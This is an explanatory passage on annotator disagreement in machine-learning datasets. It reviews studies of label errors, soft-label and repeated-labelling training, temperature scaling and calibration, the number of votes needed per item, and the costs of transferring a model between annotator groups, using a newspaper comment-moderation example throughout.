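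The error rate depends heavily on who judges. If at least two of the other three annotators must instead approve one of a label's explanations, 236 labels (27%) fail. The sentence pairs averaged 1.76 different labels before any checking, 1.50 after the annotators checked their own, and 1.28 after their colleagues checked them. Self-checking therefore removed about a third of the labels beyond one per pair, while peer-checking removed over three fifths.

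Self-checking tests more than consistency, because the annotators saw everyone's explanations in the second round and some may have changed their minds after reading a better argument. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also chose sentence pairs with known disagreement, and the error rate could be quite different among pairs that everyone had agreed on.

Their data provide a direct test of whether unpopular labels are usually wrong. When they ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the 100 most suspicious were errors. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers instead found 35 errors in the top 100. Both figures are well above the 15 expected by chance, but a project that deleted either set of 100 labels would remove more valid labels than errors. GPT-4, which could read the explanations, found 46 errors, and counting the other annotators' approvals found 47.

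VariErr has since become a common dataset for studying label variation, and it supplied the sentence-inference data for the 2025 competition. *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system that tied for first place in predicting VariErr's label distributions. The system assumes that two labels are both plausible only if their explanations don't contradict each other. This is a strong assumption, since two people can read an ambiguous sentence in incompatible ways that are both reasonable.

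### Separating readings from measurement error

Chew and colleagues used VariErr to test a statistical framework for the parts of a label. They add a fifth part, the item's difficulty, because all annotators are less reliable on harder items. They distinguish two situations. In one, all annotators are trying to report the same truth, and errors come mainly from difficult items. In the other, each annotator has a personal truth, and an error is a label that doesn't match what the annotator really thinks.

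To find out which situation fits a dataset, they model the chance that one annotator (the judge) accepts the label and explanation given by another (the labeller). If acceptance varies mostly between items, the annotators probably share one truth. If it varies mostly between labellers, or between particular pairs of labeller and judge, personal truths are more plausible. The variances below are on the log-odds scale.

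| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the judge is | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Particular pair of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits personal truths better, but their own criterion only weakly supports this, because the item variance is four times the pair variance and the labeller variance is almost zero. The largest component is the judges' strictness, and a strict judge may reject other people's reasoning more often without reading the sentences differently. Four of the 16 pairs are annotators judging their own work, so part of the pair variance could come from people favouring their own explanations. All the estimates for people are rough because there were only four annotators.

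A second analysis shows that the same labels can appear to have a problem with the items or with the annotators, depending on how error is defined. Errors varied more between items than between annotators when an error meant a departure from the consensus, but almost entirely between annotators when it meant an explanation that its author later rejected. In the model that used the second definition, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own explanations, and one who was a standard deviation less consistent rejected about 21%.

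Chew and colleagues acknowledge that a stable pattern does not prove that several views are valid. Two annotators may agree because they learned the same shortcut, and a group of specialists may consistently disagree with a group of novices.

Comparing groups can partly replace a second round. If most residents flag a comment and most non-residents don't, independent slips are an unlikely cause, even if everyone voted only once. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses this idea in a Bayesian model that estimates how competent each annotator is, as Dawid and Skene's method does, but allows groups to have different true labels. This filters out spam while keeping consistent differences between groups. However, the problem remains within each group, since someone like R5, who disagrees with most other residents, may still look mistaken.

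### Recognisable annotators

VariErr's four annotators had habits stable enough to identify them. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell which annotator had produced a given label and explanation. They converted each annotation into a vector and subtracted the part that came from the sentence pair. On new sentence pairs, the classifier was right 57% of the time from one annotation and 96% from the average of 50 annotations by the same person, compared with 25% for guessing.

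This is good evidence that the annotators differ in lasting ways, but weaker evidence that they judge items differently. Some wrote longer explanations or used more words such as "might", and a recognisable writing style is little evidence of whether a particular label was a mistake. Averaging 50 annotations also brings out general tendencies and hides how annotators read single items. Because all the labels came from the first round, the result shows consistency across items but not over time.

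In ratings, annotators' overall tendencies to rate high or low can cause more variation than anything the project wants to measure. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen for a set of sentences. Annotators' overall tendencies accounted for 29% of the random variation, their reactions to particular sentences for 23%, and the sentences themselves for 7%. The residual, 33%, mixes opinions of particular emojis with momentary error. Dropping one annotator changed which model ranked first in two of the three cases.

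### What causes the disagreement

Some disagreement might come from the logic of a sentence. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "No dogs bark" doesn't imply that no animals bark, and a hasty annotator could miss the difference. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 labels each. Whether the second sentence contained words such as "not", "few", "most" or "only" explained just 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in disagreement. Adding every other feature of this kind raised the figure to 5%.

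These words did not clearly lead to more errors either. Among VariErr pairs with several labels, 40% of those containing such words had at least one error, compared with 33% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. All the pairs had been selected for disagreement, which may have hidden a stronger effect. Choi also cites work on sentiment in tweets, where linguistic features had no meaningful link with agreement and it mattered more whether the annotators had worked at the same time.

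Experts may not be good at guessing from the text why annotators disagree. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), the reasons drawn from annotators' own explanations agreed poorly with those linguists had proposed earlier (alpha 0.30). In about 13% of the data, annotators chose the same label despite understanding the text differently.

Most annotators seem sure of their answers. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let people choose several labels, but 83% of responses contained only one. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues asked five annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. The average was 5.4 when all five agreed and still 4.7 when they split three to two.

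Riedler and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people can confidently hold competing readings. But the annotator who mistook cents for dollars may have been confident too. The workers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study changed 27% of their answers on the same kind of task within two weeks, so a confident answer may still change. Annotators can also keep a label but change their reason for it, as they often did when Riedler and colleagues replaced the first sentence with the photograph it described.

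### Facts, ambiguous texts and values

Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, had 60 students each rate 200 photographs twice for one trait. Ratings of gender correlated at 0.87 with the same person's second ratings and at 0.79 with another person's. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Dividing the correlation between people by the correlation within one person estimates how well two people would agree without momentary error, which gives 0.91 for gender and 0.60 for dominance. People's settled views were nearly the same for gender but quite different for dominance.

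Studies of taste separate these parts more fully. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* fits a model with terms for the person, the stimulus, the session and each pair of these. The share of stable variation that is personal is then

personal share = reading variance / (item variance + reading variance)

*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that this share was between 59% and 75% for voices, depending on the style of singing or speech. Yet the average correlation between a person's two sets of ratings was only 0.49. Inconsistency and personal taste can therefore both be large, and a project would be wrong to treat every inconsistent annotator as having no real opinion.

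For a factual question, such as a medical diagnosis, even perfectly consistent answers can be wrong, so the project needs an outside check. For an ambiguous text, annotators' reasons are more useful than their consistency because they can reveal a misreading. For a question about values, consistency is better evidence that a person has a real view, but people who each answer consistently for years may still be answering different questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive.

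Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Unstable ratings can therefore decide a label. The new labels aren't necessarily better, though, because removing people also changes whose values the panel represents.

An error rate from one kind of task is a poor guide to the error rate in another. VariErr's 14.7% comes mostly from students of computational linguistics doing a reasoning task, in which an explanation can be clearly wrong. It is harder to reject the reason of someone who finds a comment offensive because "it insults my neighbours", so the same procedure might find few errors even among careless annotators. When Abercrombie and colleagues' workers judged offensiveness, they differed from each other only slightly more than from their own repeated judgements, so the results for voices don't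 show that personal taste dominates there too.

The newspaper would have to measure this on its own comments, by asking a sample of annotators to rate some comments again and explain their answers. If R5 gives the bus-line comment a 1 again and says it is obviously a joke, the vote is a judgement that the majority label would discard. If R5 gives it a 5 and can't explain the earlier 1, that rating was probably a slip.

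## What training on label distributions gains in experiments

In theory, a flexible model trained on plenty of individual votes learns the population's label distribution, while one trained on majority labels becomes overconfident. Real datasets are smaller and include some mistaken votes, so measuring how much individual votes help requires experiments.

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, compared 14 training methods on six datasets.

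| Task | Items (rounded) | Votes per item | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech about Brexit | 1,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Offensive posts | 10,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Misogyny, in Arabic | 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Inference between sentences | 3,000 | 100 | 3 |
| Moral sentiment | 18,000 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Areas of law in requests for legal help | 11,000 | 5.5 | 33 |

They fine-tuned language models with about 100 million parameters on every dataset, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the five English ones. They scored each model in six ways, two using only the majority label and four using the label distribution. They counted the two halves of the inference data separately, which gave 78 combinations of dataset, model and score.

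Repeated labelling and training on soft labels each clearly beat majority training in 68 of the 78 combinations, though not in the same 68. A count by type of score shows that the exceptions cluster in one type.

| Type of score | Repeated labelling beat majority training | Soft labels beat majority training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, smaller models | 12 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Majority label, Llama 3 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
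| Label distribution, all models | 49 of 52 | 50 of 52 |

Training on majority labels is therefore still competitive when the model is large and only its top label matters, but it almost always does worse than training on label distributions when the score depends on the whole distribution.

More elaborate methods did not improve on repeated labelling and soft labels. Kurniawan and colleagues tried giving more weight to items whose annotators often sided with the majority, combining models of individual annotators, and using an evaluation score directly as the training loss. Even when a model was evaluated on the same score it had been trained on, the two simpler methods did at least as well in 23 of 26 comparisons.

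The two simple methods usually performed about equally, which is unsurprising because they have the same expected objective. With Llama 3, however, repeated labelling did better on the inference data, even though every item has 100 votes and the two objectives are identical. Training longer on soft labels did not close the gap. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that large models benefit from seeing one vote at a time, but did not test this. Repeated labelling also made that dataset 100 times larger, which adds a lot of computation when training a large model.

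### Scores for predicted distributions

One of the scores in this comparison, soft accuracy, takes the smaller of the actual and predicted shares for each label, adds these up, and averages the result over all N items:

soft accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σ min(pᵢ(y), qᵢ(y))

If 60% of annotators found the bus-line comment offensive and a model predicts a probability of 0.7, its soft accuracy on that comment is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Soft accuracy equals 1 minus the average total variation distance. When annotators are unanimous and the model is certain, it equals ordinary accuracy.

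Another score is 1 minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms so that it runs from 0 to 1. It is much more lenient than soft accuracy. If a model predicted 80% for a comment that 40% of people flagged, its soft accuracy would be 0.6, but its Jensen-Shannon score 0.88.

Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy, Σ min(p, q), is never higher than 1 − JSD. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a label is drawn from p or from q. Someone who sees only the label has an average of 1 − JSD bits of uncertainty about the coin, and their best guess is wrong with probability ½ Σ min(p, q). Uncertainty about a coin, in bits, is always at least twice the probability that the best guess is wrong, so 1 − JSD is at least Σ min(p, q).

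Entropy correlation measures whether a model is least certain about the items that divided annotators most. It is the correlation between the entropy of the votes and the entropy of the predictions. Entropy, −Σ p(y) · log p(y), is 0 for a unanimous vote and highest for an even split. The score does not depend on which label has the majority, so a model that predicts 40% "offensive" for the bus-line comment matches the entropy of the votes exactly.

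Kurniawan and colleagues asked 18 practising lawyers to compare predictions for 445 requests for legal help, to find out which score best reflects human judgement. A lawyer first chose the relevant areas of law, then looked at two methods' predictions and selected the more accurate one, both or neither. About 1,200 comparisons produced a rating for each training method. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with these ratings. One request can involve several areas of law, so soft F1 replaces soft accuracy here. It is 2 · Σ min(p, q) / Σ (p + q), which equals soft accuracy when each item's shares add up to 1.

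| Score | Correlation, RoBERTa | Correlation, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Soft F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Jensen-Shannon score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting soft F1 and the Jensen-Shannon score. The evidence for preferring them to ordinary F1 is weak, because soft and ordinary F1 did equally well with RoBERTa (one of the smaller models) and none of the correlations for Llama 3 was statistically significant. There were only 13 methods to rank for each model. The lawyers rated soft labels above majority training with both models, but with Llama 3 they rated majority training above repeated labelling.

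### A task where majority training won

The same group had earlier found a task on which majority training did better. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2024), in *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question*, trained models to highlight the words in a request that support a given area of law. About five lawyers annotated each request, and they often chose different boundaries for the same passage. One might highlight "I was fired from work" and another only "fired from work". Majority training used the words that more than half of the lawyers highlighted, while repeated labelling used every lawyer's version.

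| Model | What has to match | Majority training, F1 | Repeated labelling, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Whole passage, exact boundaries | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| BERT | Single words | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| DeBERTa | Whole passage, exact boundaries | 19.0 | 18.2 |
| DeBERTa | Single words | 55.2 | 55.7 |

Models trained with either method learned equally well which words matter. With BERT, repeated labelling was worse only at placing the boundaries, perhaps because it trained the model on the lawyers' conflicting boundaries. With DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, the remaining difference of 0.8 points is no larger than the variation between training runs.

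The predictions in this table are scored against the majority's highlighting, which favours majority training. But BERT also did better with majority training, by 23.3 to 19.9, when the researchers compared each prediction with whichever lawyer's highlighting it matched best. Kurniawan and colleagues later suggested that repeated labelling may work poorly when there are very many possible answers, as there are when a model can highlight any combination of passages.

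### Votes or just softer predictions

Training on majority labels makes a model overconfident, so almost anything that makes it less certain will bring its predictions closer to a divided vote. Some of the gain from training on votes may therefore come from lower confidence alone rather than from the information in the votes.

Temperature scaling is the usual way to make a finished model less certain. It divides the model's score z(y) for each label by a number T, the temperature, before converting the scores into probabilities:

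q(y) ∝ exp(z(y) / T)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. Suppose a model gives a comment a 5% chance of being harmful. A temperature of 2 raises this to 19%, and a temperature of 3 raises it to 27%. If the newspaper removes comments above 20%, it would keep this one at a temperature of 2 and remove it at 3. Developers normally choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the majority labels of items held back from training.

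In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain such adjustments can provide. Five crowd workers rated each of 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram as mild, moderate or severe, and the model had to predict how the votes were split. All five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments.

The main score was the Brier score, calculated for each comment as Σ (q(y) − p(y))², where lower is better. For a 60/40 split, a prediction of 0.99 scores 2 · 0.39² = 0.30 and a prediction of 0.7 scores 0.02. The table shows one model at each stage of a series of adjustments. The last row shows a different model, trained on the votes.

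| Step | Brier score | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Training on majority labels | 0.294 | 0.318 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 0.263 |
| 12-parameter map, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 0.237 |
| 12-parameter map, fitted to the votes | 0.144 | 0.233 |
| Training on the votes, then the same map | 0.137 | 0.228 |

The map takes the logarithms of the three predicted probabilities, multiplies them by a table of nine weights, adds three constants and converts the results back into probabilities. It can therefore correct a tendency to favour one level, which a single temperature can't do.

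No model could reach a score of zero, because five votes are only a sample. Bisharat and colleagues estimate that a model that knew the true shares would still average 0.069. Temperature scaling closes 50% of the gap between the first row's score and this best possible score, the map fitted to the votes closes 67%, and training on the votes closes 70%.

The estimate of 0.069 is probably too low because Bisharat and colleagues treated the observed shares as the true ones, and small samples look more unanimous than the population they come from. With five votes, the expected value of 1 − Σ p(y)² is four fifths of its true value. Correcting for this raises the best possible score to about 0.086, which makes the percentages somewhat larger but doesn't change their order.

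Training on the votes looks unimportant here partly because it comes last. Without any adjustment, the model trained on votes scored 0.155, which closes 62% of the original gap. The model trained on majority labels did slightly better once the map was applied, at 0.144. The gains overlap because both methods correct the same overconfidence, so a developer can get most of the benefit either by applying the map to an existing majority-trained model or by training a new model on the votes.

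The remaining gain from training, 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.010), is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The model trained on votes was also ahead in all five repetitions with different random seeds. It was ahead again when Bisharat and colleagues hid one vote per comment and scored the models on that vote.

Another simple alternative was to soften the labels by a fixed rule. One rule gives most of the weight to the majority level and less to levels further away on the scale. A comment with the majority label "mild" becomes 67% mild, 24% moderate and 9% severe, regardless of how its five votes were split. Training on these targets gave a Brier score of 0.167, close to the 0.155 from training on the real votes.

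These averages hide differences between comments. Training on votes brought no clear benefit for the 487 comments with the majority label "severe", which a moderator most needs to catch. After the map, the models trained on majority labels and on votes gave different top levels for 19% of comments, but differed on whether a comment was severe for only 2%.

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other datasets. The table shows how much of the gap each step had closed.

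| Data | Temperature scaling | Map fitted to the votes | Training on the votes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of bullying, three levels | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| Irony, yes or no | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| Abuse of chatbots, five levels | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement they achieved. Their conclusion that it recovers most of the gap on all three datasets does not hold for the abuse data, where more than two thirds of the gap remained after every step and the map made the predictions slightly worse.

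### When temperature scaling falls short

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) seems to contradict this. Dogah compared a temperature fitted to majority labels with one fitted to the votes, using three models on photographs with about 51 votes each and three on each half of the sentence-inference data. The temperature fitted to the votes was always better, by only 0.002 to 0.003 in Brier score for photographs but by 0.045 to 0.134 for sentences.

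The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Dogah tested which labels to use when choosing the temperature and did not train any model on votes. Bisharat and colleagues report the same comparison in an appendix. On their data, a temperature fitted to the votes scored 0.161, compared with 0.182 for one fitted to majority labels. The difference of 0.021 is real, but much smaller than the 0.112 already gained from ordinary temperature scaling.

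Dogah's larger differences probably come partly from fitting on harder items, not only from using the votes. In five of the six sentence experiments, the temperature fitted to the votes made the model's confidence match even the *majority* labels better than the temperature fitted to those labels did. The opposite should have happened if both temperatures had been fitted on similar items. But Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set and the vote temperature on half of the test items, which are unusually ambiguous.

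Dogah also found that the difference grew with model size on photographs and on one half of the sentence data. On the sentences, the largest model was right only 53% of the time and the smallest 75%, so poor accuracy could explain the pattern just as well as size.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain how a temperature fitted to majority labels can go wrong. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on many items, and the model always ranks the majority label first. On these items, the loss keeps falling as the temperature falls and the predicted probability of the majority label approaches 1, although 30% of people would choose something else.

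In a simulation that included such items, temperature scaling gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the model more confident. The average error in its confidence fell from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against labels from randomly chosen annotators.

Temperature scaling therefore corrects a model's overconfidence about the majority label. This brings predictions closer to the vote shares when the majority label is hard to predict, as with the bullying comments. When it is easy to predict, scaling may help little or even make the predictions worse.

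The results in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) fit this explanation. Kohli trained models on the same sentence-inference data, with 100 votes per item. The model trained on majority labels was already well calibrated to those labels, so the best temperature was about 1.05, and temperature scaling lowered the Brier score only from 0.118 to 0.113. Training on the votes lowered it to 0.079. Temperature scaling thus achieved about 13% of the improvement from training on the votes, compared with about 80% for the bullying comments.

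### Knowing which items are contested

Kohli also tested label smoothing, which moves a fixed amount of probability from the majority label to all the labels equally. This softens every target without using any information about disagreement. For each score, the table shows the result from the best setting.

| Training target | KL divergence (lower is better) | Entropy correlation (higher is better) |
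|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Label smoothing, best setting | 0.175 | 0.489 |
| Label distribution | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Label smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence but none of the improvement in entropy correlation. It makes the model less certain about every item without teaching it which items divide people.

Sorting the items by disagreement shows the drawback of smoothing. With a smoothing strength of 0.3, the KL divergence was 0.177 on both the third of items with the least disagreement and the third with the most. Increasing the strength to 0.5 lowered the divergence on the most contested third to 0.143, compared with 0.167 from training on votes. But it raised the divergence on the clearest third to 0.265, more than twice the 0.121 from training on votes.

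These gains also appear when the model is tested on different people's votes. Kohli trained models on the votes of 80 annotators and tested them on the votes of the other 20. The entropy correlation was 0.577 with label distributions and at most 0.417 with label smoothing.

Bisharat and colleagues found no such benefit. The correlation between their models' uncertainty and annotators' disagreement was about 0.12 whether the models were trained on votes or on majority labels. Five votes give only a rough measure of how contested a comment is, and nearly all of the bullying comments were contested to some degree, so there was less variation to predict. Their result suggests that not every dataset with five votes per item will show this benefit.

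Information about disagreement also helps only with some decisions. Bisharat and colleagues simulated a system that sends 30% of comments to a moderator and decides the rest itself. The system agreed with the majority label on 77.0% of the comments it decided when it sent the moderator those it was least confident about, and on 75.0% when it sent those with the most divided annotator votes. But this score still treats a decision on a comment with a 3 to 2 vote as either right or wrong. A newspaper that wants moderators to see contested comments would need a different test.

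### Better labels or softer labels

Collecting more votes can also help because it corrects wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from the effect of soft labels. They recruited 480 people to relabel images of handwritten digits and ambiguous computer-generated blends of two digits. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether it showed each of the ten digits.

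The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the generated ones. Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small models on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, as a range across the three models. Accuracy is measured against the new majority label.

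| Images | Gain from new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, disputed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Generated, unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Generated, disputed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

For the generated images that people agreed on, most of the gain came from correcting the labels. In a direct comparison between the original labels and soft labels, all of that gain would have appeared to come from the label distribution. Disputed images often have no clear majority label to correct to, and soft labels contributed most of the gain on them.

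Soft labels had a larger effect on how well the models matched the distribution. In the most capable of the three models, they lowered the KL divergence on disputed handwritten digits from 1.66 to 0.67, compared with training on the new majority labels. On unanimous images, the divergence barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.181. Training on majority labels therefore loses very little when people nearly always agree.

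### Two groups and one prediction

A model that matches the combined distribution better may still match some groups' votes better than others'. Bisharat and colleagues tested this on the irony data, which records annotators' gender. Men called 32% of the texts ironic and women 30%, but their majority labels were opposite on 26% of the texts. The table shows how well each model matched the votes of each group.

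| Model | Brier score, men's votes | Brier score, women's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| Majority labels, then a map fitted to the votes | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Label distributions | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Both groups gained a lot from the map and a little more from training on the distribution. The gap between them stayed about the same, at 0.037 with the map and 0.038 with distribution training. Bisharat and colleagues attribute this to the model having to give the same answer for men and women.

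A shared prediction limits how well the model can match two groups that disagree, but it doesn't by itself explain why women fare worse. If 20% of men and 40% of women find a text ironic, a prediction of 30% is equally far from both. Unequal numbers of votes from the two groups could produce a gap. For a text that 30% of each group finds ironic, sampling noise adds 0.14 to the Brier score with three votes and 0.21 with two. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge that such an effect may explain part of the gap. If each group cast only a few votes per text, chance would also explain some of the opposite majorities.

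The result therefore shows that training on distributions can benefit both groups, but it does not show how unfairly the model treats either. Annotator-level models could give each group its own prediction, but Bisharat and colleagues did not test any.

### How many votes an item needs

The number of votes needed per item depends on what the model has to get right. Kohli trained models on random subsets of each item's 100 votes and measured how much of the improvement over training on majority labels the models kept.

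| Votes per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes can estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares, and three votes often miss a label that 15% of people would choose. A dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations showed the same pattern, with three votes giving 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation.

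A simple correction can reduce the number of votes needed per item. When Kohli added a third of a vote to each of the three labels before calculating the shares, ten votes per item gave a KL divergence of 0.137, almost the same as the 0.136 from all 100. The correction did not significantly improve the entropy correlation.

The experiment always used 2,179 items, so it doesn't show whether a fixed budget is better spent on more votes per item or on more items. Kohli also used all 100 votes on each item in a separate set to decide when to stop training, which a project with only three votes per item could not do.

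When votes are scarce, how a model receives them may matter too. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained three versions of an image classifier on the photographs that Dogah used. The first was trained on the label distribution. The second was trained on one vote per photograph, drawn at random for each pass through the data, and the third cycled through each photograph's votes in a fixed order. The table shows the cross-entropy against people's votes, where lower is better.

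| Votes per photograph | Label distribution | Random vote | Votes in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Single votes gave better results in every row. The expected objective is the same, so the reason may be that changing labels keep the model from overfitting a rough five-vote distribution. The advantage tended to be slightly larger for photographs whose sampled votes were far from the full distribution. None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and with only five repetitions none could have been. Training on the label distribution also gave worse results with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that random variation between rows is about as large as the differences between methods. With the full set of votes, the methods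 performed equally well.

The comparison with majority training is clearer. A model trained on majority labels, each taken from the full set of about fifty votes, had a cross-entropy of 0.728. The model trained on distributions of five votes therefore predicted people's votes better.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tried giving each photograph another photograph's votes, which reduced accuracy to 12%, about the level of guessing. The swap also replaces most of the correct answers with wrong ones, so this drop isn't good evidence that the disagreement itself matters. Kohli's comparison with label smoothing is a better test because smoothing keeps the majority label and removes only the information about disagreement.

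They also tested changing the labels less often. Cross-entropy was 0.503 when the model trained on a newly drawn vote in every pass, and rose to 0.669 when it kept the same vote for 50 passes. A model trained on only one vote per item is therefore at real risk of memorising those votes.

However, one vote per item is enough to adjust a finished model, provided it is an individual annotator's vote and not the majority label. Bisharat and colleagues fitted their map to one vote per comment and got a Brier score of 0.146, the same as with all five votes in that comparison. The map has only 12 parameters to learn from thousands of comments, so it can't memorise them. Tao and colleagues found that one vote per item was as good as the full distribution for choosing a temperature.

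### Which scores improve

The table compares training on majority labels with training on label distributions, without any later adjustment. The inference results are from Kohli, the photograph results from Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, and the bullying results from Bisharat and colleagues.

| Score | Data | Majority labels | Label distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Inference | 76.9% | 77.8% |
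| Accuracy | Photographs | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| F1 (0 to 1) | Bullying | 0.685 | 0.696 |
| Brier score | Inference | 0.118 | 0.079 |
| Brier score | Photographs | 0.194 | 0.155 |
| Brier score | Bullying | 0.294 | 0.155 |
| KL divergence | Inference | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| KL divergence | Photographs | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| Entropy correlation | Inference | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Entropy correlation | Photographs | 0.29 | 0.39 |

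Training on label distributions raises accuracy and F1 by only about one point, and Kohli's increase in accuracy was not statistically significant. It lowers the Brier score by 20% to 47% and KL divergence by about 40%. Entropy correlation rises clearly on the two datasets with many votes per item, but not on the bullying comments.

Training on majority labels is enough if a project uses only the model's top label, particularly with a large model, or if annotators agree on nearly every item. For example, a newspaper that removes whatever most annotators call offensive would gain little from training on label distributions instead. Majority labels may work better for tasks like highlighting passages, where the model has to produce exact boundaries.

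If the newspaper instead removes comments that more than 20% of readers would find harmful, it needs accurate estimates of that share. It could keep its existing model and adjust the probabilities using one randomly chosen annotator's vote on each of a few thousand comments. Retraining on the votes would probably improve the estimates a little further. To find the comments that divide readers, it would have to train on real votes, and Kohli's results suggest collecting about 20 per comment.

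These experiments drew their training and test votes from the same pool of annotators. Even Kohli's 20 held-out annotators came from the same pool as the other 80. The gains therefore show how much better a model can predict the judgements of people similar to its training annotators, and the residents of the estate may not be similar to them.

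## Performance bounds when the annotator group changes

Suppose the newspaper's model has learned the non-residents' judgements perfectly, and the newspaper uses it on a page that only residents read. Any error beyond that due to the residents' disagreement among themselves comes from moving the model between groups. We can calculate this extra error without training anything, because it depends only on how the two groups' votes differ and how the newspaper scores the model.

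### What a perfect copy costs

Let A be the source group and B the target group, and let both judge the same items. Under squared loss, a perfect copy of A predicts A's mean rating, m(A). If Y is the rating of a randomly chosen member of B, the expected loss on an item is

E[(m(A) − Y)²] = Var(B) + (m(A) − m(B))²

Var(B) is the variance of group B's ratings, and no single prediction can reduce it. The transfer cost is the rest of the loss, which is the squared difference between the two groups' means. For the bus-line comment, the non-residents' mean is 2.2 and the residents' is 3.6. The residents' ratings have a variance of 2.24, so a model that predicts 2.2 has a loss of 2.24 + 1.4² = 4.20 on the residents, of which 1.96 is transfer cost.

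Under log loss (cross-entropy), a perfect copy outputs A's label distribution, so the transfer cost is the KL divergence

D(B ‖ A)

This value is 0.335 for the bus-line comment when a model is trained on non-residents' labels and used for residents. It is infinite for any item on which someone in group B chose a label that nobody in group A chose.

Accuracy depends only on the label that the model ranks first. If a model copies group A perfectly, its error rate against B's majority labels is the share of items on which the two groups' majorities differ. Against B's individual votes, the model's error on each of those items is 2b − 1 higher than if it had predicted B's majority label, where b is the share of B that voted for that label. The majorities differ on the bus-line comment, so the model is wrong about 80% of the residents' votes instead of 20%.

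### Two shifts that the scores rank differently

Suppose the source group splits 60/40 between "harmless" and "harmful" on one comment, and the target group splits 40/60. On another comment, the source group splits 95/5 and the target group splits 55/45. The table shows the transfer cost of a perfect copy in each case.

| Score | 60/40 to 40/60 | 95/5 to 55/45 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss on the vote shares | 0.04 | 0.16 |
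| Log loss | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Error against the target's majority label | Wrong | Right |
| Extra error on the target's individual votes | 20 points | 0 |

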